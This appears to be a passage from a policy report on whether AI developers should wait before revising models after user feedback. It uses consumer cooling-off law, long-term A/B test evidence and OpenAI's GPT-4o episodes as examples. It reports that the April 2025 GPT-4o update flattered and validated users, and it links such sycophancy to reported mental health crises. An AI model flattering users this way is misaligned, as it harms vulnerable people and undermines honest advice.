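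European lawmakers are considering rules that would protect buyers without requiring them to act. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would prohibit all traders from designing or running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for some infringements, and the rules would apply 12 months after the Act entered into force. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the member states can still change it.

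The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer harm, including the value of lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it still leaves too much of the work to users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see significant advances but question the proposal's scope, coherence and effectiveness in protecting people. The ban on manipulation might cover a chatbot that flatters subscribers into staying, but it is unclear whether its answers would count as part of an interface.

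### Why silence is not endorsement

An AI developer that waits two weeks and receives no complaints has learned very little about what its users think. They may be content, but they may also not know that anything has changed, have meant to complain and forgotten, or think, like a quarter of the dissatisfied buyers in 1981, that complaining wouldn't do any good.

The same applies if the developer keeps the old version in a menu. Suppose the developer makes a model more formal, and 2% of users go back to the old version within 30 days. The developer then asks a random sample of 1,000 users to try both versions, and 300 prefer the old one. Only about 20 people in that sample would have gone back, so roughly 280 or more of the 300 had not shown their preference by switching. The developer would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 2% figure that the other 98% accept the change.

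A waiting period for AI revisions therefore needs to include actively asking users a second time, as BITE's prompts did. An announcement in the release notes would be like the written notice in Sovern's survey, which sellers could hand over knowing that few people would read it. A message inside the app would reach more users, but most of the buyers in 1981 knew about their right and still did not use it.

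The wish to be consistent can distort this answer too. A user who sees their thumbs-up from two weeks ago next to the question may repeat it for the same reason that a buyer honors a form they filled in by hand. The developer can avoid this by leaving out the old rating and including people who never gave one. A random sample also helps because an organized campaign can fill a complaints page but can't choose who is sampled.

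A developer could adopt a version of Hoeppner's reversed default by committing to withdraw a change in tone after a month unless the users it asked preferred the new version. The developer would then have to ask users in order to keep the change. Otherwise, a developer that likes its revision gains from not asking, just as a salesman gains from not mentioning the right to cancel. The developer still could not infer users' preferences from silence, since users who like the new tone are no more likely to write in than users who dislike it, so the commitment would have to depend on the answers and not on the number of complaints.

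## What a waiting rule for AI revisions would have to specify

A developer that plans to ask its users again must decide what to do with the model in the meantime. Delay does far more harm when the model gives dangerous advice than when it has an annoying tone, so people who agree that second judgments are better can still disagree about whether to wait. The test below, its invented numbers and the comparison of three designs are this report's own reasoning. The evidence from product tests comes from the companies that ran them.

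### When waiting pays

Suppose users complain about a model and the developer has a revision ready. Whether it should wait depends on five quantities:

- p is the chance that the reaction is momentary, so that users would not endorse the revision later.
- q is the chance that waiting reveals this, if the reaction is momentary.
- L is the loss from a mistaken revision.
- d is the daily cost of leaving a real fault in place.
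- n is the number of days the developer waits.

Waiting pays when

p · q · L > (1 − p) · d · n

The left side is the loss the developer can expect to avoid by waiting. The right side is the loss expected from waiting, because with probability 1 − p the complaint is sound and users put up with the fault for n days. The table shows three cases with a 14-day wait.

| Case | p | q | L | d | Expected saving | Expected cost | Decision |
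|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about tone | 0.4 | 0.5 | 100 | 1 | 20 | 8.4 | Wait |
| Model that endorses dangerous choices | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 126 | Act at once |
| Complaint about tone, with a revision that is easy to undo | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 8.4 | Act at once and review |

The second decision is the safest of the three, because waiting would be the better choice only if the developer had overestimated the daily harm by a factor of about 25. The first is much more fragile, since a fault only two and a half times as harmful would reverse it. The third differs from the first only in that the developer can undo the change, which cuts the loss from a mistake to a tenth. Keeping the old version available therefore weakens the developer's case for delay.

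The test also applies when users in a trial love a new version. In that case, d is the benefit that everyone else misses each day until the release.

Like the convertible example, the test is a simplification. It treats a reaction as either momentary or lasting, although the same complaint may pass for some users and last for others. It also counts the same loss for each day of waiting, leaves out the expense of surveying people, and adds up gains and losses regardless of whom they affect.

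The most serious omission is that users can get used to a real fault during the wait, which hides it. Let r be the chance of this and F the loss from leaving the fault in place for good. The right side then grows by (1 − p) · r · F. In the first case, waiting was ahead by 11.6 points, so if F is 100, waiting is no longer the better choice once r exceeds about 19%. A developer that can't tell whether users have reconsidered or just got used to the fault therefore has a weak case for waiting, even on revisions to tone.

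### What long product tests have found

Online companies face a similar choice when a new feature does well in a short test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Industry tests typically last between three days and three months. The experts agreed that the size of an effect often changes after the first few days, as the novelty wears off, but that an effect seldom switches between good and bad. One platform discards the first few days of data, while some participants thought novelty rarely changed a decision.

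The most detailed figures come from *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which examined 1,098 variants of Netflix's personalization algorithms. The study predicted each variant's effect over 63 days from its first 14 days, then compared the prediction with the measured effect. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But about 79% of the variants had no significant effect at 63 days, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 79% of the time.

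The short trial identified 65% of the variants that the 63-day results justified launching, and it never recommended one that turned out significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the good variants it missed. Shorter tests could free enough capacity to run up to 300% more, so they conclude that speed is probably worth more than certainty. They also account for a loss that d leaves out, the improvements a company never tests because earlier ones are still waiting.

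A waiting period would delay large AI updates only modestly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks, so a two-week wait would lengthen that cycle by at most a fifth. The developer could also train the next version during the wait. But the wait would be far longer than the time needed to make a one-line change to a system prompt.

But the exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues list include changes to the quality of what people see, which are the closest thing in their evidence to flattery. Facebook switched off some of its quality controls, including its penalty for clickbait, for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years they were less active. YouTube did the opposite and demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Viewing time was down 0.5%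 after three weeks but had passed the comparison group's by three months.

Both companies would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a 14-day wait if they had looked only at usage. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to produce half its long-run effect on the number of daily users. If the effect builds steadily toward its limit, only 28% of it has appeared after two weeks. A developer testing a revision that may win approval by flattery therefore needs either a much longer test or a better measure than usage.

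Google's *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) shows how a few long tests can make later ones shorter. It found that people learn to notice or ignore search ads depending on the quality of the ads they have already seen. Google used the results to predict long-term effects from short-term measures. An AI developer could likewise learn which early answers predict users' later judgments, and stop waiting where those answers are reliable. Sigerson and colleagues warn that such predictions work well only for changes of the same kind, and that few platforms have run enough long tests to develop them. They mention chatbots only as a place where a similar problem may exist, so it is still unknown how often users' reactions to an AI's personality reverse.

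### What triggers the rule, and what escapes it

A consumer cooling-off rule applies based on facts that an outsider can check. The FTC rule depends on the place of the sale and the price, and a buyer need not prove that the salesman applied any pressure. A waiting rule for AI revisions also needs to depend on facts that outsiders can check, since only the developer knows why it made a change.

The rule also needs a counterpart to the FTC's $25 minimum. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, which is too many for a two-week consultation on each. One workable threshold would be whether people notice the difference. The developer could show testers a few labeled answers from the old and new versions, then unlabeled pairs. The rule would apply if testers identified the new version in more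 than, say, 60% of the pairs.

*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) proposes a different test that a developer can also apply in advance. The study classified 30 changes to AI companions and chatbots partly by whether each one removed or restricted something that supported a user's relationship with the AI, and 22 did. The first removal of GPT-4o scored high. The flattering update of April 2025 scored low, because the same model and features remained available. A waiting rule with this trigger would have applied to the removal, which users protested, but not to the flattering update, so it would also have to cover noticeable changes in manner.

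The same study shows why a safety exception has to be narrow. Safety or compliance was a reason for 15 of the 30 changes, commercial or organizational reasons accounted for 11, and product development for five, with one change counted twice. If labeling a change "safety" were enough to skip the wait, half of these changes could have skipped it. Some were hardly emergencies, such as Character.AI's removal of characters that had drawn copyright claims.

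The inequality suggests a stricter standard: exempt a revision only when a single day's delay loses more than the entire wait could save. In the dangerous-choices case, each day of delay has an expected loss of 9 points and the wait would save 5, so the developer should act today. In the tone case, a day loses 0.6 points and the wait saves 20, so the revision would not be exempt. Nobody will know these numbers exactly, but the rule could require a developer that claims the exception to publish its estimates, much as the FTC's emergency waiver requires a signed statement from the buyer.

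### How long to wait

The length of the wait depends on how quickly it becomes clear that a reaction was momentary. Suppose that in the tone case, this becomes clear for half of the momentary reactions within 14 days, for half of the remainder in the next 14, and so on.

| Days waited | Expected saving | Expected cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11.7 | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| 14 | 20.0 | 8.4 | 11.6 |
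| 24 | 27.8 | 14.4 | 13.4 |
| 28 | 30.0 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| 60 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 1.9 |

The best wait is 24 days, but 28 would be nearly as good and 14 would get most of the benefit. A 60-day wait would have almost no net benefit. This partly answers the objection that no one can know the right length, because on these figures a rule can miss it by a week or more with little loss.

The rule must also specify when the waiting period starts. A developer that releases a revision in stages could follow the European rule for orders delivered in several parcels and start the period when the last group of users receives the revision. If the developer holds the revision back from general release, the period should start when test users first get access, since nobody learns anything from the new version while it is not in use.

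### Who may stop a revision, and what they go back to

A consumer who withdraws from a contract during a cooling-off period doesn't have to explain why, but OpenAI's testers had no comparable power over the April 2025 update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found that version too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up an internal chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI described these doubts more mildly.

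A waiting rule could give such a team a right like the consumer's, to hold a release for 14 days without proving a fault. The rule might allow only two holds a year, so that the team couldn't block every change it disliked. A hold would be useful only if someone investigated during it. In this case OpenAI was already working on tests for sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, so two weeks might have been enough to check a vague impression by measurement.

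Whoever reverses a revision also needs a sound version to return to. OpenAI went back to the GPT-4o of late March 2025, but that version was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman publicly said had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reversal left users with a milder form of the same fault, unlike the return of a vacuum cleaner, which puts the buyer back where they started.

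The name GPT-4o covered more than one version of the model, which complicated its retirement. Wu (2026) points out in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI never offered a dated copy of the later GPT-4o through its API. When the company removed the continually updated version on February 17, 2026, the newest fixed copy left was from November 2024. OpenAI had also confirmed in September 2025, while GPT-4o was still on the ChatGPT menu, that the system could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, whichever one the user had picked. A rule that promises users the old version therefore has to specify which version that is and when the developer may override their choice.

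### What users are told

An AI rule equivalent to Europe's 12-month extension for uninformed buyers would start the period for going back only once the developer has told users, inside the app, what changed and how long they have. Under such a rule, the period would not have started for the April 2025 update, which OpenAI did not proactively announce because it expected the change to be subtle.

*Disrupted Companionship* found that in 20 of its 30 cases, users did not get adequate information before the change. In 22 cases, they got no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations or continued access to the old model. Advertising a new product does not count as notice that an old one will disappear. Boles notes that OpenAI advertised GPT-5 before its release but gave users no notice that they would lose the older models.

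Notice may also do less for users than practical help. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), summarizing the results for these disruptions, reports immediate increases in expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts on Reddit. Several of these reactions were worse where the change had disrupted the relationship or the company had offered no help with the transition. This correlation is based on a small number of events, but it supports keeping the old version available over announcing its removal more politely.

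If a developer delays only its use of ratings, it should tell users that too. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a design guide for AI products, advises companies to say when feedback will take effect and warns that a model can almost never be improved immediately. A short message could do this and also prompt the user to reflect: "Thanks. We'll ask you about this answer again in two weeks, before we use your rating."

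### What to ask when the wait is over

A buyer can withdraw without giving a reason, but a developer that wants a second judgment on a revision has to choose what to ask. Usage is the easiest measure to collect and among the least suitable. Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who tested the flattering version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day, so two more weeks of the same measurement could have made the mistake look like a success. A study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, but the finding means that developers can't treat more use as proof of benefit.

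A thumbs-up is also ambiguous. Google PAIR's guide cautions that people may interact with an item out of passing curiosity, and suggests that observing them for longer can give a more accurate picture. To judge a change in tone, the developer could ask people to choose between unlabeled answers from the two versions. To judge a change in advice, it should ask people how things turned out, or simulate the outcome, as Liang and colleagues did when they tested hindsight training.

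The choice of whom to survey matters as much as the question. Sigerson and colleagues point out that short tests contain too many of a product's most active users and can miss occasional ones altogether. A developer should therefore sample from everyone who has an account, and settle beforehand what result will lead to what decision. It might promise to keep a new tone only if at least 55% of 1,000 randomly chosen users prefer it, since a sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Without such a promise, the developer could treat a result of 48% as a reason to keep the tone.

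### Three designs applied to two cases

A waiting rule could take one of three forms. The developer could delay the revision itself, or revise at once and review the change on a fixed date. The third option is to delay only the use of ratings in training, so that no rating counts until the user confirms or changes it two weeks later. The table applies each design, with a 14-day period, to the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users and to the model's removal and return that August.

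| Design | Update of April 2025 | Removal and return of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the revision | Release moves from April 24 to May 8, unless further tests stop it | GPT-4o stays until August 21. If the rule covers only responses to users, OpenAI removes it on August 7 and can't restore it until August 22 |
| Revise and review | Release on April 24 and rollback within days, with a review due on May 8 | GPT-4o returns at once, with a review due on August 22 |
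| Delay the use of ratings | New ratings reach training only after users confirm them | No effect on the removal or the return |

A delay before the April release would have given OpenAI time to act on the testers' doubts. But if nobody had used that time, OpenAI would have released the same model on May 8. The rule would also have needed an exception for the rollback.

Revising and reviewing is close to what OpenAI did, and it limited users' exposure to a few days, but OpenAI had not fixed a date for the review. A review of the late-March version two weeks after its release would have fallen in April, before OpenAI chose the next version, and might have caught the flattery while it was still mild. But the late-March version became the default again, and OpenAI did not replace it with a less validating model until GPT-5 in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had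 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Their count does not establish how many of these crises a less flattering model would have prevented, but it is a reason to set d high for this kind of fault.

Delaying the ratings would address what OpenAI identified as a likely cause, the new training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It would not have delayed the rollback or any other repair, and a two-week delay in ratings matters very little when major updates come every ten weeks. But it would not have been enough, because the March version was already too flattering before OpenAI added that signal. The approval that decided the April release also came from an A/B test, which a rule about training would not cover. The rule would therefore also have to cover the ratings that developers use to choose between finished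 versions.

In August 2025, OpenAI faced two decisions that a single waiting rule would have treated alike. One was whether to restore GPT-4o. This affected only the subscribers who selected it, and OpenAI could undo it, so a mistake would have done little harm and there was little reason to wait. The other was whether to change GPT-5 for everyone. VentureBeat reported that within a week of the launch, Altman was planning a personality for GPT-5 that would feel warmer than its current one but less polarizing than GPT-4o's. That plan concerned the same complaint about tone as the first worked case, and waiting would have been sensible.

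OpenAI would also have learned something about p by waiting. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the protest's hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting spiked in August, continued through the autumn, and was highest around the retirement in February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported three days before the retirement that users were in revolt again, partly because they found the newer model cold. These users' reaction was not momentary. But the posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each, and a hashtag selects for the most committed users. Among the other subscribers who complained in the first week, p could still have been high.

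A review on August 22 could have separated the two groups by asking samples of users who had and hadn't gone back to GPT-4o to compare it with GPT-5. OpenAI promised only to watch usage, and it announced its decision 174 days after agreeing to bring the model back. Of the posts in Wu's study that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said that nothing available was an adequate replacement. Usage counts can't reveal this, but OpenAI could have learned what the replacement lacked from a survey in the third week, while it was still deciding how to train the replacement.
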